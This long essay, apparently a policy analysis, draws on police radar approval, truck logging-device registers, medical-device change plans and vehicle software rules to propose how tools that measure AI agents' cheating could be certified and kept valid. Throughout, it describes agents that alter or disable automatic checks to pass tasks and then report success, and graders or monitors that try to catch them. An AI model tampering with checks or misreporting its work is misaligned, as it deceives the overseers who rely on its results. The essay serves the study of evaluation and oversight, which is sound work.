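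Evaluation tools will often have features that a laboratory cannot test. The example tool might offer a mode for teams of 200 agents, but no laboratory has reference cases for that mode. Because the tool is software, the certification body could require a version that does not run in the untested mode, or that marks every result from that mode as not covered by the certificate.

### The handover to industry

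In its November 2024 notice, NHTSA said it would immediately stop processing applications. Manufacturers that still wanted their devices verified could pay for it under a voluntary programme based on a standard written by a professional body, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

The drafters of IEEE 2450, *Standard for the Performance of Down-the-Road Radar Used in Traffic Speed Measurements* (2019), started from NHTSA's 2016 specification, which they meant to replace fully. The standard covers performance requirements and tests but "does not define a product conformity program", so it leaves open who tests a device and who decides whether it has passed.

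NHTSA's notice fills that gap with private certification bodies. Each must be accredited under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, which means that another body has checked its competence and impartiality. The standard bars anyone who evaluated a product from deciding whether to certify it. Devices that pass get a verification mark and a place on a verified products list. The programme also includes surveillance, meaning further checks after a device is listed.

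Surveillance is an improvement, because the 2016 guide did not provide for retesting a listed model that had not been changed. Accreditation also gives buyers more assurance than a laboratory's own account of its qualifications. But the manufacturer now pays the certifier as well as the laboratory, and can choose between certifiers if there is more than one. Under the old scheme, NHTSA paid the technical advisor, who therefore had no reason to please the manufacturer.

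Manufacturers also have considerable influence over the standard. The IEEE Instrumentation and Measurement Society's *TC Annual Reporting Form* (2025) lists 18 members of the responsible committee in 2024. Nine worked for makers of radar or lidar devices, and none gave a police force as an affiliation. The manufacturers' involvement is unsurprising because they know the technology best, but a committee on AI evaluation tools should probably have more members who rely on the results.

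It is unclear how much of this programme exists. NHTSA set 21 November 2025 as the date for retiring its list, but the 15 September 2025 edition does not mention retirement, and public confirmation that NHTSA withdrew the list on schedule is hard to find. The notice refers manufacturers to a NIST web page for the names of accredited certifiers. The text of that page, which NIST updated on 10 August 2026, lists no accredited certifiers or verified devices.

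IEEE runs certification programmes for products ranging from online age verification to electrical equipment in nuclear power plants, but it advertises none for police radar. Another organisation may have started one, but a police department that wanted a verified products list in 2026 would have had trouble finding it.

Lidar is in a worse position. In its notice about radar, NHTSA also announced the end of the whole enforcement technologies programme, which approved lidar too. IEEE has no finished lidar standard to take over. It authorised work on its *Standard for the Performance of Lidar Used in Traffic Speed Measurements* in February 2017, but in 2024 the working group was still developing a target simulator for some of the tests, and the standard was still an open project at the start of 2026. If NHTSA retired the lidar list along with the radar list, 21 current models lost their official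 listing with nothing to replace it.

NHTSA did not mention federal grants in the notice either, although the old list mattered in practice because eligibility for grants depended on it. A manufacturer has less reason to pay for verification if no purchase depends on it. Anyone planning a list of AI evaluation tools should settle who will require a listed tool before deciding the details of the mark.

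### A register without tests

NIST's *Conformity assessment* defines the term as showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. The term covers both certification by an outside body and a supplier's declaration, in which the maker states that its own product meets the requirements. A federal register of truck equipment shows what can happen when a list depends on such declarations.

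Electronic logging devices record truck drivers' working hours, which federal rules limit to prevent fatigue. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) keeps a register of the devices that trucking companies may use, and for years manufacturers got their devices listed by certifying them themselves. In a Heavy Duty Trucking report, the consultant Brandon Wiseman notes that FMCSA had not historically tested the devices, inspected the hardware or verified the vendors' claims before listing them.

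FMCSA has since removed many of them, with 14 revocations between mid-October and 8 December 2025, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA moves against non-compliant ELDs* (2025). In early December, the agency announced that it would vet devices before listing them. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* reports that FMCSA had removed 25 devices that year by then, and that some of the trouble came from manufacturers re-registering revoked devices. The agency gave no timetable for the new process. Wiseman's *FMCSA to tighten ELD self-certification process* (2025) notes that it does not require the third-party certification that Canada uses.

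Almost a year later, FMCSA made its largest removal. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the agency revoked 133 devices at once in November 2026 and that the American Trucking Associations called for a new approval system. *Cracking down on fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) also gives 133, but FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) gives 121.

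These removals show that a great many devices stayed on an official register until someone checked them. The number removed doesn't measure the share of self-certified devices that were bad, because FMCSA presumably investigated the most suspicious ones first. Much of the burden fell on the trucking companies that had relied on the register. According to J. J. Keller's *3 ELDs removed from FMCSA's list* (2025), companies affected by the revocations of 8 December 2025 had to switch to paper logs or logging software at once and install a different listed device within about 60 days. If they missed that deadline, inspectors would take their drivers off the road.

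FMCSA has a fuller procedure for removing devices from its list than NHTSA did. It publishes the names of revoked devices, sets a deadline for replacing them and, according to one notice, restores a device once its maker has corrected every deficiency. NHTSA's guide mentions removal only in passing. A list of AI evaluation tools would need both NHTSA's tests before listing and a removal procedure like FMCSA's.

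If an evaluation tool's approval were revoked because its grader was faulty, users who had kept their logs could run a different grader on them and correct the old results. If the harness had failed to record some of the agent's commands, users would have to repeat the runs, which might be impossible if the developer had withdrawn the model.

A grader's error rates need an outside test. An evaluator might use a bad grader for years without noticing, because a cheating rate of 3% looks as plausible as one of 6%. Self-certification is quick, which helps when tools change often, but it seems acceptable only for claims that anyone can check, such as the text of the tasks or the hash of the files.

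### Who could test AI evaluation tools

A laboratory that tests evaluation tools would need people who can run agents safely, a stock of labelled runs and enough computing power for thousands of new runs. Most organisations that already have these are evaluators themselves. Gray Swan publishes cheating rates, and UK AISI built its own monitor to detect cheating. Neither should test a tool it built. Either could competently test other people's tools, but it would then be judging alternatives to its own work.

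Universities have less of a conflict of interest, and radar testing took place at one, but they may struggle to keep permanent staff and a secure set of reference cases. Commercial testing companies are used to that kind of work but would have to hire people who understand AI agents. The program might reasonably start with two or three laboratories of different kinds, and the certification body could send some tools to two of them to see whether the results agree.

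The certification body needs less computing power and more independence. A government institute could do the job, as NHTSA did. NIST is an obvious candidate in the United States because it publishes guidance on AI evaluation and is legally required to coordinate conformity assessment across federal, state and local government. However, a government may end a programme when its priorities change, and it may itself want to use the results against a developer.

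A private certifier could get accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065, and its laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Neither standard contains a method for testing a cheating grader. Accreditors assess laboratories for particular methods, so somebody would first have to write the specification sketched in the earlier sections.

Most existing AI certificates don't cover the accuracy of evaluation tools. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and IEEE's CertifAIEd programme assesses the ethics of autonomous systems, so a company could hold both and still measure cheating with a grader that misses half the cases.

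Legislators have also concentrated on the models. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. These organisations would need evaluation tools, and a law of this kind could require them to use listed ones, much as federal grants required listed radar.

### How to pay for the tests

Labelling alone would take 900 hours of work if three people each spent ten minutes on each of 1,800 runs. The laboratory could use the same labelled runs to test several tools, but only if the tools' makers never saw them. It would also have to replace the runs as agents learned new ways to cheat.

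Under NHTSA's arrangement, the manufacturer paid the laboratory and the agency paid the reviewer. The simplest improvement is for the toolmaker to pay a fixed fee to the certification body, which then chooses and pays the laboratory. The laboratory would get the same amount whether the tool passed or failed, and its next job would come from the certification body. The certification body would still depend on fees, so part of its budget should come from elsewhere.

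This arrangement assumes that the tool has a maker who can pay. Radar units sell for enough that manufacturers can recover the cost of testing, but researchers give many evaluation tools away. A fee of several hundred thousand dollars would keep those tools off the list and leave only products from a few companies, even if the free tools were better. The organisations that use the results could pay for the testing instead. For example, a regulator that accepts cheating rates as evidence could fund tests of the free tools it sees most often.

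### What access each body needs

The radar laboratory needed only the device, its manual and its accessories, but a laboratory testing the example tool needs the tasks, the harness code, the grader with its exact instructions, and the method of analysis, as well as full logs. UK AISI's monitor read each agent's complete reasoning, which developers do not always give to outsiders. A grader that catches 95% of cheating with that reasoning may catch far less without it, so the laboratory should test the grader both ways and list the results separately.

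The toolmaker should not have access to the laboratory's labelled runs, since it could tune the grader to them. If the certification body published the tasks, developers could train their models on them, but if it kept them secret, readers could not judge whether they were sensible. It could publish a few sample tasks and a hash of the complete set, and keep a sealed copy to settle disputes.

The certification body needs the laboratory's complete records, including failed and repeated tests, and permission to rerun a sample of the tests. The laboratory may need access to some unreleased AI models, because a tool tested only on public models might fail on a more capable one that a developer has kept internal. The certification body does not need that access.

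In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

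OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is far more access than evaluators usually get through a public interface. With it, assessors might notice, for example, that a harness had failed to log something, which is hard to see from outside. But the assessors examine the companies and their models, and nobody certifies the tools they use. The developers also chose their own assessors, much as radar manufacturers chose their laboratories. The comparison with bank examiners is weak here, since a bank cannot choose its examiners or end their access.

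If a listing depended on the assessment, limits on redacting or delaying the report would need to be tighter. A toolmaker could reasonably ask a laboratory to remove a task's answer, but it should not be able to remove an error rate or delay news of its tool's failure, because people would go on using the tool during the delay.

### An entry for the example tool

The table below is a possible list entry for the running example. All the names and test results in it are invented.

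| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Example Tool 1.0, with the hash of its files |
| Measures | Share of runs in which an agent changes or disables the automatic checks after instructions to leave them alone |
| Does not measure | Other kinds of cheating, or cheating in work other than program repair |
| Tasks | 100 repair tasks, each run five times; ten are public |
| Harness and limits | The maker's own harness, one agent, no internet access, one hour, three times the stated memory |
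| Grader | A fixed open-weight model with the listed instructions; a person confirms every flagged run |
| Access needed | Full logs, including the agent's reasoning |
| False alarms | None in 1,500 honest runs (95% upper limit 0.2%) |
| Cheating caught | 285 of 300 runs, or 95% (95% interval 92% to 97%) |
| Accuracy of intervals | The 95% interval contained the known rate in 190 of 200 trials |
| Lowest rate reported | 2%; below that, only an upper limit |
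| Runs without a result | At most 5%, with the range of rates they allow |
| Not tested | Teams of agents, other harnesses, logs without reasoning |
| Prediction of ordinary use | Not established; the result describes behaviour under test |
| Specification and test | Edition, laboratory, dates, number of earlier attempts, who paid |
| Status | Listed, suspended or withdrawn, with the date of the next check |

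The size of the test determines the lowest rate the tool can report. The 500 clustered runs may be equivalent to only about 167 independent ones, so finding no cheating would only rule out a rate above roughly 3 ÷ 167, or 1.8%. A developer could not use this tool to support a claim that its model cheats in less than 1% of runs, however good the grader was.

The listed error rates are for the grader and the human reviewer working together, measured on the kinds of cheating in the laboratory's labelled runs. The tool will probably miss more cheating if a buyer's agents cheat in subtler ways. The entry gives no cheating rate for any AI model, because the certificate covers only the tool.

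Sixteen rows is a lot compared with the four columns for the Ranger EZ. Radar entries can be short partly because everyone knows what speed is and partly because the specification already fixes the tolerances and test conditions. If several AI tools met a common specification, it could cover memory, time limits and the treatment of missing results, and the entries could omit those rows. The rows on what the tool measures and what the laboratory did not test would have to stay, because buyers are most likely to get those facts wrong.

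## What happens when the tool or the model changes

Manufacturers usually keep changing a product after a laboratory has tested it. NHTSA's 2016 guide required a manufacturer that upgraded a listed radar or lidar device to put it through the complete set of tests again. The guide's examples of upgrades are adding or removing a feature, changing software or hardware in a way that alters performance, changing how the device operates, and giving it a new name or appearance that could cause confusion.

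A broader disclaimer in the same guide treats a device with any modification to its hardware, firmware or software as non-conforming until the new version has been tested and reviewed. Under this disclaimer, a firmware update that only dims the display at night would make the device non-conforming, although the guide's examples suggest that the update probably needs no test because the device measures speed exactly as before. NHTSA would not resolve the conflict, since the guide states that the agency does not advise on modifications or make technical determinations about them.

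So the manufacturer had to judge whether its own change mattered, and it had an obvious reason to call the change trivial, because otherwise it had to pay for every test again. The rule also discourages repairs. An update that fixed a false reading would make the device non-conforming until it passed the tests again, and a police force that followed the list strictly would keep using the faulty version in the meantime.

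NHTSA's September 2025 list includes approved upgrades as variants in its footnotes. One footnote covers new hardware and firmware for three Stalker radars. Another covers upgraded firmware for the Genesis III/G3 with its K-band antenna, although the device also works in the Ka band. None of the footnotes gives a version number, so an officer with a Stalker DSR could not tell from the list whether the radar's firmware was the original, the approved upgrade or something later.

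Modifications by a third party void the listing unless the original manufacturer has specifically approved them. Approved modifications presumably still need testing, because the disclaimer applies to modifications from any source.

A change in the specification affected a device's listing much less than a change in the device did. Device models listed before 1 October 2016 stayed on the list when the tests and review procedures changed, unless circumstances required their removal. This is tolerable for radar, since an old unit still converts the same Doppler shift into the same speed. But the listing of a grader that detects cheating by AI agents should expire after a year or two, because agents find new ways to cheat.

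### When the tool changes

Editing an evaluation tool is like updating a radar device's firmware. If the maker of the example tool corrects a logging fault or rewrites the grader's instructions, the hash of the files changes, and the certification body can decide what to retest.

A grader that runs on another company's servers is harder to control, because the company may update the grading model without telling the toolmaker, and the tool's own files and hash will stay the same. Suppose an agent cheats in 4% of runs, and the grader catches 95% of cheating and wrongly flags 0.2% of honest runs. The tool reports a cheating rate of 4.0%. If an update raises the false-alarm rate to 2%, the tool reports 5.7%, and readers will probably conclude that the agent is cheating more often.

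Using a frozen open-weight grader, as in the sample list entry, prevents this. If the toolmaker insists on a commercial grader, the laboratory can keep a set of recorded runs and have the grader judge them again at intervals. This takes far fewer runs than measuring an agent afresh, because the logs are identical and only the verdicts can differ. Suppose six verdicts change, all from honest to cheating. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all six being in the same direction would be about 3%.

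Users change tools too. Anyone can edit a free evaluation tool, and a company might swap the listed grader for a cheaper one. The radar rule on third-party modifications would work here if the certification body, rather than the toolmaker, had to approve them, because a toolmaker's consent is no evidence that the cheaper grader is accurate.

### When the target model changes

A radar unit tested in 2016 can measure a car designed in 2026, because a new car model does not change what speed is. Police also do not use a reading from March to show how fast someone was driving in June.

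People use evaluation results from one version of a model to judge later versions. If a developer measures a cheating rate of 4% in March and updates the model in June under the same name, customers may keep relying on the 4% figure. It is still right for the March version, but it may be wrong for the June version they are using.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently made some Claude models' answers worse, although Anthropic had not meant to change the models. One fault, which sent requests to wrongly configured servers, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour.

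Users complained in both cases. They would be less likely to notice an agent that had started cheating slightly more often, because a cheating agent reports success.

A model update can also break the tool's calibration, since the grader's error rates come from logs of earlier models. Suppose the new version cheats in 8% of runs instead of 4%, but the grader catches only half of the cases instead of 95% because the cheating is better hidden. If false alarms stay at 0.2%, the reported rate rises only from 4.0% to 4.2%, even though the actual rate has doubled. The new version might also work so fast that the one-hour limit no longer creates time pressure, or the developer might stop supplying the reasoning that the grader reads.

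Each new version of the target model needs new runs, and someone has to check the grader on logs from that version. A radar laboratory doesn't have to retest speed-measuring devices when a carmaker releases a new car.

### How many runs it takes to notice a change

An evaluator who suspects a change can run the old and new versions and compare their cheating rates. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of independent runs needed is approximately:

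runs of each version ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level. The 7.84 is the square of 2.8, which is the sum of 1.96 (for the 5% level) and 0.84 (for the 80% chance). For a rise from 4% to 8%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0016, or about 550 runs of each version.

| Old rate | New rate | Independent runs of each version |
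|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12% | 180 |
| 4% | 8% | 550 |
| 4% | 6% | 1,900 |
| 4% | 5% | 6,700 |
| 0.8% | 1.6% | 2,900 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Repeating tasks also raises the number needed, because runs on the same task tend to give similar results. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 550 runs become about 1,650. Testing both versions on the same tasks offsets some of that increase, since a task that leads one version to cheat will usually lead the next to cheat as well.

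The developer may have retired the old version by the time anyone wants to compare it with the new one. If the evaluator has 500 independent runs of the old version, about 580 runs of the new one give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 8%. No number of new runs gives that chance for a rise from 4% to 6%, because the old figure is too uncertain. An evaluator who expects a model to change should collect more runs at the start than the first result seems to need.

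Faults that affect only some requests are even harder to detect. If 16% of runs go to faulty servers, where the agent cheats 8% of the time instead of 4%, the overall rate rises from 4% to about 4.6%. To detect the increase, the evaluator would need about 16,000 runs before the fault and another 16,000 during it.

Gradual changes cause a similar problem. If each of ten updates adds half a percentage point, the cheating rate rises from 4% to 9%. Detecting one step, from 4.0% to 4.5%, takes about 25,500 runs of each version, so each update would probably pass a comparison with the one before. Detecting the full rise by comparing the tenth update with the original takes about 380 runs of each. Each update should therefore be compared with the version that the evaluator first measured.

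An evaluator can check for changes more cheaply by sending the same short question hundreds of times in March and again in June, then comparing how often each answer comes up. Comparing single answers would not work, because server load can alter an answer even when the model is the same. In the Thinking Machines test, 992 of 1,000 answers gave the same birthplace for Feynman. If the evaluator got that result in March and only 950 in June, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, though the cause might still be the server and not the model. Such a difference would be a good reason to repeat the expensive runs, but it cannot show whether the cheating rate has changed.

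### When test items leak into training

An evaluation tool can stop being valid even if its files do not change. If a developer trains a model on the test tasks or their answers, the model may pass from memory. Radar does not have this problem, because the cars it measures cannot learn from its specification.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a fault and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI produced the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 older tasks and leaving out the flawed ones. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

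One reason was faulty tests. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features missing from the description. Because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were truly impossible, a model could legitimately score at most 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

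The other reason was leakage. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns, adapting its approach as it went. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers and could have passed on hints, but another model checked the strongest cases for that. The experiment is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. It does not show how much this raised their scores, although OpenAI also found signs that models did better on problems they had seen.

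A certificate tied to a hash of the benchmark's files would have stayed valid throughout, even as the scores depended more and more on what the models had memorised.

The company recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 the company withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and engineers identified 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space but whose hidden test required two.

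A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The company's figure is higher, probably partly because it includes tasks with lax tests, which let an incomplete repair pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or memory.

The two benchmarks failed for somewhat different reasons. OpenAI found much less leakage in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete repair word for word. Most of the faults in its tasks were there from the start, so a testing laboratory could have found them before listing the benchmark, but no inspection in 2024 could have found leakage into models that did not yet exist.

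Leakage raises scores on a test of skill, but it would probably lower a cheating rate, because an agent that remembers the correct repair has no reason to tamper with the checks. If an agent knew the answers to half of the example tool's 100 tasks and never cheated on those, its cheating rate would fall from 4% to about 2%, even though the developer had not made it any more honest.

### Published rules and secret tasks

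Publishing the radar specification does little harm. A manufacturer can read every test in advance, but the simplest way to make a unit read correctly at 20, 50 and 70 mph is to make it measure speed. Publishing an AI evaluation's tasks could do more harm, because training a model on them may be easier than making it honest in general.

OpenAI recommends putting public datasets behind a password and filtering training data for canary strings. A canary string is a distinctive piece of text that the author puts in a test file so that developers can recognise the file and leave it out of training data. Filtering depends on developers looking for the string, and it fails if someone copies a task to another website without the string. OpenAI also recommends having experts write tasks privately, which costs more.

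But secrecy has a serious disadvantage. An outsider could audit SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public. A secret set with 30% of its tasks broken might stay on the conforming products list for years, because only the toolmaker and the laboratory could find out.

Test tasks also become harder to keep secret as they are used. To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally has to send the tasks to the developer's servers, where the developer could keep them. A contract can forbid that, but the evaluator would have trouble checking that the developer complied. And a model that was not trained on a task may still find its answer online, as happened in many of the runs that Cursor audited.

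A certification body could publish the rule on what counts as cheating, the instructions for writing tasks and the grader's error rates, while keeping the current tasks secret. It could replace a quarter of the tasks each year and publish the retired ones, so outsiders could check them for faults, though only after the tasks had been used. The laboratory should run the old and new tasks on the same frozen model. Otherwise, a harder batch would look like a change in the agents.

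Comparing a model's results on public and secret tasks can also reveal leakage. If the two sets are equally difficult and a model cheats in 4% of runs on the secret tasks but only 2% on the public ones, it may have seen the public tasks before. By the formula above, detecting that gap takes about 1,100 independent runs on each set.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical device regulators have longer experience than AI evaluators with products that keep changing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled device submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the agency authorises both, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

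FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a plan with three parts. The maker describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them and what results count as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. The August 2025 edition recommends the same three parts.

A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. If a maker departs from the plan, its device is generally in breach of the law, and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction. The maker does not have to make every change in the plan.

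FDA gives far more help than NHTSA did. It encourages makers to discuss a plan before submitting it and will advise them on whether particular changes belong in it. The current guidance also has a decision flowchart and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

A plan for the example tool might allow its maker to replace the grader with a newer version. The new grader would have to judge the laboratory's labelled runs, raising no false alarms in the 1,500 honest ones and catching at least 276 of the 300 cheating ones. The pass mark has to be lower than the 285 that the listed grader caught, because an equally good grader would catch fewer than 285 about half the time. A grader that caught 95% of cheating in the long run would reach 276 about 99% of the time, and one that caught only 90% would reach it about 15% of the time.

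Those odds assume a single attempt, so the laboratory should run the test and the plan should limit the number of attempts.

American medical device law also deals with gradual change. A maker often gets a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the earlier device has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version FDA authorised, as it was before any changes under the plan. A certification body could likewise compare each new grader with the one the laboratory originally tested.

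A change plan would do little about updates to the target model, because the toolmaker does not make them and may not hear about them. The model's developer could submit its own plan, but developers often cannot predict how training will change a model's behaviour. They could more realistically promise to repeat a listed evaluation after every update and publish the result.

### Identifying the software

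Carmakers can change a vehicle's software over the air long after a customer buys it. *UN Regulation No. 156* governs these updates in countries that apply it under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals. In a presentation, Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis says the aim is that the software on a vehicle "is and stays compliant" with its type approval.

The regulation provides for an identification number for the software relevant to a particular approval. A car might have one number for its steering software and another for its brakes. The maker has to change the number when an update leads to a new or extended approval. It also has to keep a register, open to audit, that lists the software versions behind each number and includes checksums or similar data that reveal alterations. Inspectors can read the number, or the software versions, through the car's diagnostic port.

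Before each update, the maker must assess and record whether the update will affect an approved system and whether the old test results will still apply to the vehicle. Under the regulation, the maker reports any modification that affects the technical performance of the approved type, and the approval authority either accepts it or requires a further test report. The maker makes the first judgement, as it did under the radar scheme, but it must record its reasoning, and the authority can overrule it.

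*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's approval authority, the VCA, describes the regulation as audit-based because assessors examine the maker's management system and interview the people involved. The certificate for that system lasts at most three years, but its expiry does not invalidate approvals of existing vehicles.

The regulation itself has changed. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) describes a proposal to revise the provisions on identification numbers, and the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) made those amendments binding from 4 June 2026. Under one interpretation, given in a request for clarification that GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, every approval the maker assesses during an update needs a number, unless the maker plans no software updates for that system.

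An evaluation tool could print a similar number on every result, and the number would link to a public register of the exact tasks, harness, grader and settings. A tool that measured both cheating and hacking skill could have a separate number for each, so that editing the hacking tasks would not affect its listing for cheating.

Target models need identification numbers even more than the tools do. Many developers already sell dated versions of their models, but a useful number would also have to change when the developer altered the model's standing instructions or the software that runs it. Even then, outsiders would have to trust the number, because they can't read the files on a developer's servers the way an inspector reads a car's diagnostic port. The number also would not have revealed the faults at Anthropic in 2025, because nobody knew at first that some requests were going to the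 wrong servers. The short-question tests are a useful addition because they check the model's behavior without relying on the developer's label.

### Separating the software that matters

Makers of weighing scales and fuel pumps also update their software. OIML's *General requirements for software-controlled measuring instruments* (2023) sets requirements for legally relevant software, broadly the part that can affect a measurement or its security. In a shop scale, that includes the code that turns a sensor signal into a weight, but not the code that displays advertisements. The maker can change the advertisements without a new approval if it keeps the two apart, so that the advertising code cannot alter the weight.

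Guidance from WELMEC, an association of European legal metrology authorities, has separate requirements for software separation and for downloading legally relevant software to an instrument (WELMEC, 2023). WELMEC (2026) defines an audit trail as a continuous, time-stamped record of events such as software updates and changes to an instrument's settings. According to a summary by the Czech metrology institute (CMI, 2019), the certificate should give the approved software's identifier and explain how to display it. The officer with the Stalker DSR could have used that information to check its firmware in a minute.

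Separation would only partly work for evaluation tools. The maker of the example tool could freely change its charts, billing and user accounts, as long as that code could not write to the logs or verdicts. The tasks, harness, grader and method of analysis, which make up most of the tool, would all be legally relevant. Parts of the harness that look harmless can matter a great deal, as the code for extracting answers did in the joint test by the American, British and Singaporean institutes.

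A language model used as a grader cannot be divided in this way. Nobody can identify the part of the model that recognises cheating and certify that an update did not change it, so any change to the model requires a test of the whole grader.

An audit trail is easier to adopt. The example tool could record and date every change to its grader's instructions, time limit and tasks. A reader who saw the reported cheating rate fall from 6% to 3% could then check whether the toolmaker had rewritten the grader's instructions the week before.

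### Rules for changes to the example tool

The table below combines these arrangements into a possible set of rules. NHTSA requires complete retesting, but under these rules the tests would depend on what has changed.

| Change | What the laboratory does | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| New charts or billing | Confirms that the code cannot alter logs or verdicts | Still valid |
| New grader | Has it judge the sealed set of labelled runs | Users can regrade their stored logs |
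| New harness | Repeats the scripted runs and stress tests | Still valid unless the old harness was faulty |
| New tasks | Runs old and new tasks on the same frozen model | Comparable only after allowing for any difference in difficulty |
| New version of the target model | Checks the grader on a sample of that version's logs | Describe the old version only |
| Leak of the tasks | Withdraws them and asks developers when they trained their models | Doubtful for any model trained after the leak |

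The toolmaker would start most of these procedures, but it might not know about an update to a target model. Anyone who publishes a cheating rate should therefore have to state the model version tested and the dates of the runs, and to withdraw any claim about the current version once the developer announces a new one.

Targeted retesting is also much quicker. The laboratory has already paid for the 900 hours of labelling, so a new grader only has to judge the same 1,800 runs, which might take a day. If the toolmaker had to wait months for a complete retest, as a radar manufacturer might, users would have to keep using a grader known to be out of date. But the laboratory could not reuse the same runs forever, because each pass or fail gives the toolmaker a little information about them.

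## Checks before and after each use

Type approval shows how one unit performed on the day a laboratory tested it. A patrol officer may be using a different unit of the same model ten years later, after drops, repairs and several winters. One burned-out segment in the display can turn an 8 into a 9, so a unit that correctly calculates 80 mph shows 90. Officers therefore have to check the unit themselves, and the radar module of NHTSA's *Speed-Measuring Device Operator Training* (2018) describes four tests for doing so.

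The first is a light test, in which the officer turns on every segment of the display and looks for gaps. The second is the internal circuit test. The officer presses a button, the unit feeds its own signals through its processing circuits, and a particular number must appear. If any other number appears, the unit goes out of service until a technician repairs it.

The internal test leaves out the microwave transmitter and receiver, so a unit with a faulty antenna could pass. NHTSA forbids manufacturers to label the test switch "Cal" or "Calibrate", probably because calibration needs an outside reference and this test compares the unit only with itself. If the test signal and the speed calculation relied on the same slow clock, the two errors could cancel and the unit would show the right number. For similar reasons, instructors teach officers to say that they perform "functions tests" and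 do not calibrate the unit.

The tuning fork provides an outside reference. The officer strikes it on something fairly firm, such as the heel of a shoe, and holds it an inch or two from the antenna, which should point away from traffic. With a 65 mph fork, the display must read 64 to 66. If it doesn't, the officer repeats the test and withdraws the unit if it fails again. The fork must match the unit's frequency band. A 65 mph fork for X-band radar vibrates at about 2,040 hertz, which a K-band unit would display as 28 mph.

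The tuning fork tests the antenna as well as the circuits, but neither it nor the laboratory simulator can detect a unit that transmits at the wrong frequency.

### Two forks for moving mode

Moving mode depends on two measured speeds, so the officer needs two tuning forks. Suppose they imitate 35 and 65 mph on a K-band unit. The officer strikes the 35 mph fork and holds it in front of the antenna, and the unit should show 35 mph as the patrol car's speed. The officer then adds the 65 mph fork. The unit should treat 65 mph as the closing speed and display a target speed of 65 − 35 = 30 mph.

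The forks vibrate at about 2,521 and 4,682 hertz, and the difference of 2,161 hertz is the shift a 30 mph car would produce. The tolerance for each displayed speed is 1 mph, so the unit passes if it shows 34 to 36 mph for the patrol car and 29 to 31 mph for the target.

Some units can also measure traffic moving in the same direction as the patrol car. The higher fork then represents the patrol car's speed, which is normally greater than the difference between the two cars' speeds.

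| Mode | Patrol speed shown | Target speed shown |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite direction | 35 mph | 65 − 35 = 30 mph |
| Same direction, target faster | 65 mph | 65 + 35 = 100 mph |
| Same direction, target slower | 65 mph | 65 − 35 = 30 mph |

The two-fork test checks the unit's arithmetic, but not whether the unit will use the right reflections on the road, which was the problem in the shadowing that the Bureau observed. The fourth test helps check for that problem. The officer drives at a steady speed and compares the patrol speed on the display with the car's certified speedometer. A speedometer is a rough reference, but this is the only one of the four tests that uses reflections from a real road.

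### Checks at each end of a shift

NHTSA considers it fair to assume that a unit was working properly during a reading if it works properly before and after. Police forces may therefore require tests at the start and end of each shift. The assumption is reasonable for lasting faults, such as a failed circuit, but weaker for intermittent ones, such as a loose cable that fails only on rough roads. If the second test fails, every reading since the first test becomes doubtful.

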